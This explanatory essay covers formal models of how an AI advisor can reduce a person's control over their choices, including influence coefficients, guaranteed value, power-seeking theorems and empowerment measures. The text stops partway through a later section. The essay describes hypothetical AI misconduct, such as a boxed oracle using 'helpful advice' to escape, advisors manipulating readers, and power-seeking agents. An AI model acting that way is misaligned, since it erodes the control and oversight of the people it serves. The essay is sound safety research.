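# Measuring how much control a person keeps when an AI advisor shapes their choices

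## An advisor that can only talk, and a person free to ignore it

An AI advisor acts only by sending messages. It doesn't drive cars, sign contracts or run other software, so its answers change the world only when somebody reads them and acts. Writers on AI safety call such a system an oracle, and some have long regarded the restriction as a safeguard in itself, because the person who receives the advice is free to ignore it. Recent formal work measures how much control over events the person keeps while receiving advice. That amount depends a good deal on what the person would do without the advice and on what the advisor is able to say.

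### The oracle proposal and its critics

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, later argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine the results of superhuman systems and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reported both proposals and argued that confinement could not work. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house with a thin data line to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

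Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the proposal in detail in *Thinking inside the box*. They defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found even so narrow a system hard to control. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists two of their controls: restricting the answers to yes or no, and resetting the system after each question so that it cannot carry on a long campaign of social engineering. According to the 2017 paper, oracles are attractive because they can influence the world only through the user. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) more cautiously credits question-answering systems with some safety advantages, because they "do not directly affect the world" and do not plan for the long term. The word "directly" is important here, since such systems can still affect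 the world through the people who use their answers.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that even a perfectly boxed AI can still affect the world through its answers. One of their remedies, the counterfactual oracle, is designed so that the system gets no reward for manipulating its readers. On a small random share of occasions, nobody sees the answer. An automatic process waits for the true outcome, scores the answer against it and rewards the system. On all other occasions, the system shuts down without a reward before anyone reads its answer.

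However, an advisor with no incentive to change events can still change them, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's own simulation illustrates. They trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company's profit equals 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. They wrote that reaction into the simulation, so the figure isn't evidence about real markets. But the example distinguishes whether an advisor has an incentive to change events from whether its words change them, which the free-to-ignore premise conflates.

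Researchers still debate whether limiting an AI to answering questions makes it safe. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 warning that isolating a misaligned system as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety. It also cites a prominent current proposal of a similar kind, the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a non-agentic system that combines a world model with a question-answering machine. Meanwhile, people already use large language models much as the early proposals imagined. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) looks at people who ask them subjective, personal questions. The paper notes that most research on reliance concerns tasks with checkable answers, and that it remains unclear whether people who defer to an AI come to feel less ownership of their judgments and actions.

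Oberman (2026), in the single-author preprint *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turned the old worry into a mathematical model. He argues that being free to ignore advice in each exchange doesn't keep a person safe over a long relationship, because the share of advice they follow can drift without their feeling any loss. The consequences also depend on how often the person actually ignores advice, not only on whether they are free to.

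### The vocabulary of repeated decisions

Oberman's model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of someone who makes a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. Take a driver on the way to work. The *state* is the situation at the start of each round, here the junction where the car is. An *action* is something the driver can do there, such as turning left or right. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. For example, a left turn might lead to the river road with probability 0.95 and to a diversion around roadworks with probability 0.05. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can include chance. The driver's policy might be to always turn left at the church and to turn left at the bridge with probability 0.8.

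A *utility* gives each round a number from 0 to 1 for how well it goes by the driver's own standards. The river road might be worth 1 and the ring road 0.4. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much later rounds count. With γ = 0.9, the next round counts 0.9 times as much as the present one, the round after that 0.81 times as much, and so on. A driver who gets utility 1 in every round forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten rounds. The general formula is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about a hundred. Oberman also uses γ to describe how long the relationship lasts in a given deployment and how much of it the advisor remembers.

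The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose the driver normally takes the river road 70% of the time and the ring road 30%, and with a navigation app running takes the river road 50%, the ring road 30% and the tunnel 20%. The largest change in any event's probability is 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, a shift of that size in one round can change the round's expected utility by at most 0.2. Oberman concedes that the distance ignores where the shifted probability lands, so a slow tunnel and a fatal crash count the same.

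### The influence coefficient

Oberman models advice as a mixture. For anything that could happen in a round,

probability with advice = (1 − ε) × (probability if the person acts as they would have anyway) + ε × (probability if the person does what the message directs).

The weight ε, called the *influence coefficient*, is the probability that the person follows the message in a given round instead of doing what they would have done anyway.

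He gives the example of a person who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The person's goals are the same, and only ε has grown. Suppose it went from 0.1 to 0.9. At a junction where the person would turn left out of habit and the assistant says to turn right, the car would have gone right one time in ten at the start of the year and nine times in ten at the end. The assistant's message may also steer the car more precisely than the person could alone. The action is simply "drive", but the turn-by-turn route can take the person to places they would not have reached driving from memory.

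At ε = 0 the messages have no effect, and the advisor is fully a boxed oracle. At ε = 1 the person never acts on their own intention, and the advisor is in effect a direct agent acting through them. In between, the total variation distance between a round with the advice and the same round without it is ε times the distance between the directed course and the default one. If the message directs something the person would never have done, the distance is exactly ε. Oberman has to measure this distance over the action and the next state together, since advice can change what people do and still leave them in the same state.

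The same mixture appeared earlier in operations research on designing helpful recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, call the weight the adherence level, θ. At θ = 0 the person always keeps to current practice, and at θ = 1 always follows the algorithm. They prove that the best advice for the mixture is also the best advice for a person who follows the algorithm with probability θ in each period, independently of other periods. They therefore don't have to model why people deviate.

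The cited field data give a rough sense of the size of the influence coefficient. In one retail experiment, merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time. The coefficient there was at most 0.29, because merchants may have accepted some recommendations that matched what they would have chosen anyway. Adherence to medical treatment should be close to the coefficient, since few patients would follow a prescribed regimen unprompted. The World Health Organization puts long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%.

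Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also construct a counterexample to the premise, in which a good advisor leaves a doctor worse off because she is free to ignore it. An algorithm recommends a new treatment that the doctor, acting on her own judgment, does not know how to follow up. With a discount factor of 0.5, her usual practice earns 0.5 and full adherence earns 0.55. If she follows the algorithm half of the time, she earns 0.275, because she starts treatments that she then mishandles.

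The mixture leaves out much of what people do with advice. A driver who hears "turn right" may infer that there is traffic ahead and take some third road, but Oberman excludes this response, which neither obeys nor ignores the advice. ε also applies equally to every message in a round, so a driver at ε = 0.9 would follow a direction into a lake as readily as one onto the motorway. Few drivers behave this way. Oberman calls the single coefficient a caricature, since real trust varies by domain and habit varies by task, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their version to let adherence vary with the state and the recommended action. The plain mixture probably overstates the danger from outlandish messages. It fits better where a bad recommendation looks just like a good one.

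### Two actions and three questions

Oberman's smallest example has one state and two actions. Each round the person does A, a hard task that they value, or B, an easy alternative. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and a person alone does A every time. The advisor can direct either action. In the full version, one of the messages directing B also raises ε in later rounds, but suppose here that ε stays at 0.3 and the advisor always directs B. The person then does A with probability 0.7 and earns 0.7 per round on average. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 7, compared with 10 for the same person alone.

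If the advisor always directs A, the person earns 1 every round, exactly as they would without an advisor. Whether they have lost any control depends on what control means. One measure is how much the person can guarantee themselves whatever messages come, which is 0.7 per round because the advisor could switch to B at any time. A second is how far the advisor can move events from the course they would otherwise have taken, which is 0.3 in total variation. A third is whether the person's aims make a difference, measured by how much more often B would happen if the person came to value B instead. This depends on how the advisor responds to the change. The table gives all three measures at ε = 0.3 for advisors that have the same messages available but use them differently.

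| What the advisor does | Average payoff per round while the person values A | What the person can secure per round | How far the advisor can move events | Rise in the probability of B if the person comes to value B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always directs B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 (from 0.3 to 1) |
| Always directs A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 (from 0 to 0.7) |
| Directs whatever the person values | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 (from 0 to 1) |

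What the person can secure and how far the advisor can move events are the same in every row, because both depend on what the advisor could do, and all three advisors could do the same things. An advisor that always pushes A can't be distinguished by payoffs from one that follows the person's wishes until the person stops wanting A.

Oberman borrows from political theorists who drew similar distinctions. Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something they would not otherwise do, which corresponds to how far the advisor can move events. In Philip Pettit's republican theory, a person is unfree if someone else is able to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that ability is never used. This is why it matters what the person could secure whatever message the advisor sends. Steven Lukes described a further kind of power,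 the shaping of what people want, which is characterized by the people subject to it reporting no grievance. An advisor that gradually taught the person to prefer B would be exercising this kind of power, but Oberman's model leaves it out because it holds the person's utility fixed.

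## Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee no matter what messages they receive, and the advisor's power by how much its messages can change what happens. He derives both measures from four requirements, which also rule out the best-known measure of power.

### Four requirements

Oberman argues that a measure of power should not depend on a probability distribution over utilities, because the person already has one utility and there is no reason to average over others. The measure should also track steering rather than luck. A prisoner who gets excellent meals whatever they do is lucky, but steers nothing. It should have a meaningful zero and one, so that it is exactly zero when the messages have no effect and equal to the power of someone acting directly when the person always complies. Finally, it should allow a loss to be calculated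 by subtracting what the person attains as events actually unfold from what they could have attained at the start.

Both the person's measure and the advisor's must avoid depending on priors or luck. They can divide the other requirements, with the advisor's measure supplying the zero and one and the person's supplying the loss figure.

### Averaging over goals

The requirements on priors and luck are aimed at POWER, a measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined for AI agents whose goals nobody knows in advance. They counted a state as powerful if an agent there could do well at many different goals. For a state s,

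POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (best total reward achievable from s − reward at s itself).

Subtracting the reward at s removes credit for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the total to a per-round figure. The average needs a distribution over reward functions, and in the worked example each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end then scores 1/2, the average reward of the state where it is stuck. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there scores 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An agent that can visit the other state but must return immediately scores 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

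The ranking is sensible, but the dead end offers no choice at all and still gets half the maximum score. Oberman objects that POWER confuses control with expected luck, since a state that gives an agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER even though the agent controls nothing. The scores also depend on the distribution. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that if all the reward is at the dead end, the dead end has the maximum possible POWER.

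They got around this by proving theorems about most distributions instead of any particular one. Roughly, if the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, then shuffling the rewards among the states favours the state with more options at least as often as the state with fewer. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to theorems of this kind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting shuffled rewards reveals little about behaviour, because an agent pursues its actual values, not rearrangements of them. He also imagines an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single state of being shut down with a large network of states. An agent can move freely within the network but never leave, and every state in it is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep.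 By the counting argument, most reward functions now favour entering, so designers could neutralize a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much alike, but this would concede that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

Thorstad is writing about whether AI agents will seek power, but Dreamland also applies to people. Under independent uniform rewards, someone who can do nothing but switch freely among 99 nearly identical videos has a POWER of 0.99, while someone who can only choose between keeping their job and leaving it for good has about 0.67. Few people would say that the person switching videos has more control over their life.

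Oberman also cites Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) as a critic of reward priors, which is only partly right. Tarsney uses randomly generated utilities himself and concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. One of his definitions of power is more relevant here because it involves no averaging. An agent has at least as much power in position X as in position Y if, from X, it could bring about every probability distribution over final outcomes that it could bring about from Y. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so this definition will rarely rank the options a person actually faces. Tarsney proves that any notion of power that agents with random goals would tend to pursue also leaves some options unranked.

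Oberman starts from much the same idea and uses the person's own utility to compare the cases it leaves unranked. This suits his question better than it would suit that of Turner and colleagues, who needed a distribution because the agents they studied didn't exist yet, but it requires somebody to know what the person wants. He also considers other measures. He finds that empowerment, which measures control over future states in bits, doesn't give a useful figure for loss, but he would accept suitable scores of goal-attainment power in place of his own.

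### The set of possible futures

To compare everything that two people could bring about, Oberman needs a way to write down a whole future. He uses the *occupancy measure*, which records the share of discounted time that the process spends in each state with the person taking each action:

f(state, action) = (1 − γ) × sum over rounds t of γᵗ × probability of that state and action in round t.

With γ = 0.9, the first round has a weight of 0.1, the next 0.09, the next 0.081 and so on, and the weights add up to 1. In the A/B example, a person who does A in the first round and B in every later round has an occupancy of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. The discounted total is the sum of each occupancy times its utility, divided by 1 − γ. Here it is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which matches the single payoff of 1 the person receives in the first round.

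The *feasible set* contains every occupancy measure that the person can produce by choosing one policy or another. Alone in the A/B example, they can produce any split from all A to all B. The *dominance order* ranks one situation at least as high as another if its feasible set contains the other's. This is equivalent to guaranteeing at least as much under every possible utility function. If Ann can produce every future that Ben can, she can do at least as well as Ben whatever the two of them want. If Ben can produce some future that Ann can't, there is a utility function that rates this future above everything open to her. (The converse needs the feasible set to be convex, and it is, because people can choose between policies at random.)

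Many pairs of people remain unranked. Oberman compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one. Somebody who mainly wants to collect paintings would prefer to be the wealthy person, while somebody who wants to walk in the hills would prefer to be the mobile one, so neither ranks above the other. Any single score needs a further input, such as a utility function, to rank them.

Taken literally, though, the order ranks far fewer pairs than this example suggests. For any state, there is a utility that assigns 1 to each round spent in that state and 0 to every other round. Because the occupancy measure includes the opening round, a person who starts in that state gets value immediately, while a person who starts elsewhere has to reach it first and can get at most γ times as much in total. Every state therefore beats every other state under some utility, so the order never ranks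 two different states of the same decision process. It doesn't place a free person above a prisoner, because someone who wanted only to be in the cell would do better starting there. If wealth and mobility are part of the state, it doesn't place a wealthy, mobile person above a poor, housebound one either.

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the reward of the starting state, and Tarsney by counting only final outcomes. Oberman's main result still holds because it compares the same person in the same state at different levels of influence.

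### The guarantee

Once an advisor has some influence, the futures that a person can produce depend partly on its messages. Oberman therefore asks what the person can be sure of. For a utility u, a state x and an influence coefficient ε, the *guaranteed value* is

W_u(x, ε) = max over the person's policies of the min over the advisor's message policies of the person's discounted total.

For each plan the person could choose, the advisor picks the messages that damage it most, and the person chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome. Mathematically this is a zero-sum game, but it doesn't require believing that the advisor is hostile. The plan can respond to everything that has happened so far except the content of the messages, so it gives the person a "message-independent fallback". The calculation also holds ε fixed forever, so W describes the person's position at one moment in a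 relationship where ε may be rising.

The person's power is the collection of these values, one for each utility. In the A/B example, where the worst messages all direct B, the guarantee is 1 − ε a round, or (1 − ε)/(1 − γ) in total. Somebody who valued B instead would also have a guarantee of 1 − ε a round, because the advisor can direct A as well. The guarantee would be 1 − 0.4ε a round for somebody who rated A at 1 and B at 0.6, and 1 for somebody who rated both at 1.

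Oberman proves that raising ε never raises any of these values, provided that the messages can direct anything the person could do (the echo condition). This is because an advisor whom the person follows 30% of the time can reproduce the effect of one they follow 10% of the time, by sending the weaker advisor's messages a third of the time and otherwise telling the person to do what they were going to do anyway. Any harm that was possible at 10% is therefore still possible at 30%. Because the result holds for every utility, it also holds for any score that respects the dominance order, so researchers can accept it without agreeing on the best score.

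It is less clear that the guarantee meets the requirement about luck. A person chained up in a pleasant place has a high guaranteed value if pleasantness is all they want, which is the fault Oberman finds with POWER. Their guarantee would be low under most other utilities, so the guarantees across all utilities do reflect the chain. But Oberman's loss figure uses only the guarantee for the utility the person actually has. If somebody is indifferent between A and B, that value stays at 1 as ε rises from 0 to 1. They are no worse off by their own standards, so the figure shows no loss, even though the advisor ends up making every choice.

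### The advisor's deviation

The advisor's power is the greatest total variation distance its messages can create between the occupancy measures with and without the advisor, while the person follows their default policy throughout. In the A/B example, the default course is all A. An advisor that always directs the person to B moves a share ε of their discounted time from A to B, so its deviation is ε.

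Oberman treats this as Dahl's definition of power in mathematical form, with the default policy as what the person would otherwise do and ε as the extent of the power. However, ε can be high even when an advisor has no power in Dahl's sense. An advisor whose only message is "do A" could have an ε of 0.9 over a person who always does A, but it could never get them to do anything different. Deviation would be zero in this case, which fits Dahl's definition. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added a less visible kind of power, the ability to keep options from being considered before anybody contests them. Oberman matches this kind of power with the shrinking of the guarantee.

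He has reasons for measuring the two parties differently. A driver using a navigation app can still reach every place they could have reached unaided, so counting reachable futures would attribute the driver's own skill to the app. Measuring deviation from the default excludes that skill. But it would be a poor measure for the driver, who wants to know how well they can still do. A message might leave the present course of events unchanged and still rule out an outcome they could have had.

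The two measures also differ in that the guarantee is based on the person's best plan and the deviation on their usual one. Suppose a person values A but out of laziness always does B when alone. Their guarantee is still 1 − ε a round, although alone they would earn nothing. An advisor that always recommends A would raise their earnings from 0 to ε, producing a deviation of ε. The deviation would be the same for an advisor that always recommends B to a diligent person who would otherwise do A. Oberman accepts that deviation counts helping and derailing alike because he intends it to measure threat.

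Total variation doesn't measure how bad a displacement is, but Oberman keeps it because it can be used to bound the value lost under every utility function with values between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance, the obvious replacement, accounts for how far probability has to move, but it requires a distance between every pair of states, which the model doesn't define.

The guarantee fills part of the gap by reflecting how bad the choices an advisor can direct are. Suppose a driver's utility is 1 for the usual road, 0.99 for a slow tunnel and 0 for a crash, with ε = 0.3. An advisor that can direct only the tunnel lowers the guarantee for the round by 0.003, and one that can direct the crash lowers it by 0.3. However, the worst available message always sets the guarantee, no matter how outlandish it is, and using the same ε for every message is least realistic for outlandish ones. If people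 resist bizarre instructions, they can probably secure much more than W.

### How much a given influence can cost

The person's loss is the best total they could earn alone minus their guaranteed value. Oberman shows that, under the same echo condition, this loss lies between 0 and ε/(1 − γ)².

The upper limit assumes that the person sticks to the plan that would be best for them alone. In each round, the advisor diverts them with probability at most ε. If diverted, they lose at most everything from that round onward, which is worth no more than 1/(1 − γ). Each round therefore adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the loss, and the discounted sum over all rounds is at most ε/(1 − γ)².

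At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.05/0.01 = 5, out of a possible 10. The actual loss in the A/B example is only 0.5, because the person loses a single round's payoff 5% of the time and starts afresh in the next round.

A small change to the example brings the loss much closer to the bound. Suppose a person who does B once can never do A again. They then earn something only until they first follow the advisor. The probability that they have not yet followed it is 0.95 in the first round, 0.9025 in the second and so on, which gives a discounted total of 6.55 and a loss of 3.45. The advisor's deviation is 0.345, although it can shift the person's choice in any one round by only 0.05.

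The irreversible example is the worst case in the model. A person who has never followed a message has lost nothing so far, and a person who has followed one can't do worse than earn 0 from then on, so the loss never exceeds the ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))) lost in that example. Oberman's bound is higher because it counts a ruined future again each time the advisor diverts a person whose future is already ruined. That bound is a version of the simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning that limits how much an inaccurate model of the world can distort estimates of value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) tightens the lemma itself, with a bound that grows less than proportionally as the model's transition probabilities become less accurate.

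| γ | ε | Most the person could earn | Oberman's bound on the loss | Loss if B is irreversible | Loss if B costs one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 3.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 30 | 8.11 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 33.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 500 | 84.0 | 5 |

The linear bound is informative only if ε/(1 − γ) is below 1, meaning that the person expects to follow less than one message over the effective horizon. Otherwise, the bound is at least as large as everything the person could earn. At the 50% adherence reported for long-term medical treatment, the horizon would have to be shorter than two rounds. The bound will therefore rarely be useful for an assistant that somebody consults every day.

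Oberman takes the bound to show that influence "has to be bought before control can be lost". This is true, but the irreversible example suggests that a little influence can be enough. With a horizon of a hundred rounds, an advisor whom the person follows 5% of the time can make them lose 84% of what they could have earned. How much they can lose depends at least as much on whether mistakes are reversible as on how often they follow advice.

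### The kind advisor

In the original A/B example, an advisor that always recommends A doesn't reduce the person's payoff but leaves their guarantee at 1 − ε. A natural objection is that this person has lost nothing, because they do what they wanted for as long as they want to, and the supposed loss consists of events that never happen.

Oberman replies that the person "could not resist if it stopped". Suppose ε has grown to 0.9 and a new owner retrains the advisor to direct B. The person's payoff drops from 1 to 0.1 a round. If ε were 0.1, it would drop only to 0.9. Before the change, the payoff is 1 in both cases, so only the guarantee distinguishes them.

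This reply draws on Pettit's republican theory, which equates freedom with non-domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the idea to Roman law. A free person could choose as they wished, within a standard range of choices, regardless of what anyone else wanted them to do, while a slave could not, "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". In Prospect's interview *Just freedom*, Pettit says that people can't be free if they live under someone else's power, even if that person is really nice to them. In a conversation published by Persuasion, he gives the example of the British Parliament in the 1760s, which repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the American colonists were still under its power.

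In the same conversation, Pettit describes a rival tradition that counts only actual interference as a loss of freedom, and by that standard the person with the kind advisor is entirely free. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Pettit notes that in 2023 Niko Kolodny challenged the role republicans give non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do. A person choosing an advisor might reasonably want to know how likely the bad messages are, which the guarantee does not reflect. If an advisor recommends B one time in a million, its user's expected loss is tiny at any ε, but the guarantee measures how far the user depends on the advisor continuing to recommend B that rarely.

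The comparison with a master is weakest where the person can stop listening to the advisor, as a driver can by switching off the app, because a slave can't dismiss the master. Pettit assumes that a hindrance makes a choice less free only if it is not subject to the agent's own will. Oberman's definition doesn't allow for switching off, because ε stays fixed however bad the messages get. In the A/B example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.9, the guaranteed total is 1 out of 10, but a person who noticed after three bad rounds and ignored the advisor from then on could secure about 7.6.

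Which figure is more accurate depends on the kind of reliance. Someone who uses directions to save effort can stop whenever they like, so the republican argument applies only weakly to them. It applies more strongly to the driver who can no longer reconstruct the route after a year, because that driver still won't know the way if they stop following directions, at least until they relearn it.

Another difficulty for the republican view is that nearly everybody can harm the people around them, and removing every such ability would itself take a great deal of interference. Republicans answer that power dominates unless something other than the powerful party's good will checks it. The same distinction applies to advisors. Training the advisor to prefer recommending A leaves the guarantee at 1 − ε. Blocking every message that directs B, with a filter the advisor can't alter, raises the guarantee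 to 1 for a person who values A. The person receives the same advice either way, so they can't tell from the advice whether the developer trained the advisor or added the filter.

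## Power as reaching goals, and as influence in bits

The guaranteed value depends on the person's utility, which an advisor's designers usually don't know and which may change. Researchers have proposed two kinds of score that don't depend on that utility. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence later events, regardless of their goals. Goal-attainment power adds up the person's chance of reaching each of many possible goals if they pursued it. A 2026 proof connects the two scores, and accompanying examples show how badly they can disagree.

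### Influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 by treating the world as a communication channel. A channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the most information, on average, that the sender can get through it. Here the signals are the person's actions, and the receiver sees only the later state of the world. If that state always reveals which of eight actions the person took, the capacity is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, write the original definition as

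empowerment(s) = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions in the next H steps; state after H steps),

where I is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning the actions reduces uncertainty about the state.

In a deterministic world each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A driver who can turn left or right at each of three junctions has eight possible routes. If each route ends in a different street, the driver has 3 bits. If roadworks leave only two streets where the routes can end, the driver has 1 bit. The prisoner who gets excellent meals whatever they do has 0 bits, because empowerment doesn't count good outcomes that the person's actions can't affect. Randomness also lowers empowerment. A driver choosing between two turns has 1 bit if the car always goes the chosen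 way, but only 0.39 bits if each turn goes the wrong way 15% of the time.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (*Empowerment*, 2013) describe empowerment as a mixture of controllability and observability, since an influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. They also warn that agents don't follow the pattern of actions that achieves the maximum. A driver who wanted to send as many bits as possible would pick turns at random, so the maximum is used only to score the driver's position.

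Ji and colleagues distinguish this *potential* empowerment from *effective* empowerment, the influence that a particular way of behaving actually has. A hiker on a summit with many paths down has high potential empowerment, and hikers who set off down different paths exercise effective empowerment. The two are easy to confuse, and most work on training AI systems maximizes effective empowerment or something close to it.

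Supporters of empowerment have long conjectured that it helps with almost any goal, and Ji and colleagues prove part of this. In a world with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent there can adapt to a reward function it learns about later, provided the reward function is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no direction. If the distribution is lopsided, or the states form a continuum, an agent can have high empowerment and still adapt hardly at all. Human goals are surely lopsided, since far more people care about reaching a hospital than about how the pebbles in its car park are arranged.

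This also helps explain why Oberman finds empowerment unsuitable for calculating losses. In a deterministic world, losing one bit of empowerment halves the number of reachable states, but the lost half might contain everything the person cared about or none of it.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back in without asking which one the person has. They define a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which the driver is at the station. The person's *capability* for goal g in state s is

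- 1 if the goal already holds in s;
- 0 if the process has ended and the goal doesn't hold;
- otherwise γ × the expected capability in the next state.

Here γ discounts for the person's delay in reaching the goal. Suppose the station is two junctions away, γ = 0.99, and at each junction the driver takes the correct turn 90% of the time and is otherwise lost for good. The driver's capability is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.79. This is the discounted probability that the driver would reach the station if they wanted to, whether or not they actually want to.

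Goal-attainment power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

power(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals of capability(s, g)^ζ.

If the person can bring about any one of k goals for sure, and there is no penalty for delay, each capability is 1 and the power is log₂ k bits. Eight such goals give 3 bits, the same as the driver's empowerment with eight streets.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms. They require that capability be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, that it depend only on the probabilities of what happens, and that its value at each step follow from its value at the next step. These and some technical conditions leave a family of possible formulas. They choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest member, and they acknowledge that this choice is pragmatic.

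Four axioms imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal: the names of the goals don't matter, any gain in capability raises power, unreachable goals add nothing, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect how the situations compare. Under a fifth axiom, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each term must grow faster than capability. If an equal delay to all goals must also never reverse a ranking, each term must have the form capability^ζ with ζ above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that the power from unrelated choices add up. For example, a person who freely picks one of 4 restaurants and one of 8 films can reach 32 combinations, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

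Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. Part of their reason is symmetry. If chance picks one of k outcomes whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, and at ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the mirror image of complete control. (Their full framework also requires that every state belong to some goal. The current state then always counts as one attained goal, which keeps the score from going below zero. These toy cases drop that requirement.)

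The preference for reliability is the axiom most open to dispute. Suppose a person can toss either of two coins, and the four possible results are all different. They can attain each result with probability 1/2, so at ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and their power is 0 bits. Somebody with no choice, who faces a single certain outcome, also has 0 bits of power. But the person with the coins does influence events, and their empowerment is 1 bit, because anyone who sees the result can tell which coin they tossed.

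The list of goals is a bigger difficulty. If it counts 99 nearly identical videos as separate goals, a person who can only switch between them scores 6.6 bits, while a person who can only keep or leave a job scores 1. POWER had the same problem with independent random rewards, and weighting every listed goal equally comes close to assuming that distribution. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the score if some goals come in many more variations than others.

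### When a longer menu reduces power

Adding a reachable state never lowers empowerment, but adding an option can lower goal-attainment power because that score allows for a person's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham model a *Boltzmann-rational* person, whose chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its value, at a rate β. If exactly one of k options leads to the goal, the person picks it with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), which falls as k grows.

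Suppose e^β = 20, so the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. The table shows the calculation for ζ = 2.

| Number of options | Chance of picking the one they want | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.32 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.64 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.97 | −1.38 |

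This person has less power with a hundred options than with five. Their power is greatest with (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 here. A system that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

Mistakes alone don't limit the best menu length, though. At ζ = 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 20k/(k + 19), which keeps rising towards 20 as the menu gets longer. At ζ = 1.1, the best menu has 190 options. The best number of suggestions therefore depends heavily on how much weight the advisor's designers give to reliability, and the axioms require only that ζ be above 1. The model also makes every unwanted option equally tempting, whereas people can quite easily find one name among a thousand in an alphabetical list.

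The same reasoning favours asking for confirmation. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers their capability by 1%. A system that obeys at once gives them a capability of 0.89 for whatever they want. If it first asks them to confirm, and starts again when the two answers differ, their capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it very slightly, because the person is more likely to make a mistake and have to start over.

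### From attainment to influence

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) links the two scores through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events. This is how much an observer would learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. If the person is equally likely to want any of four rooms and always walks into the one they want, the observer learns 2 bits.

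Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

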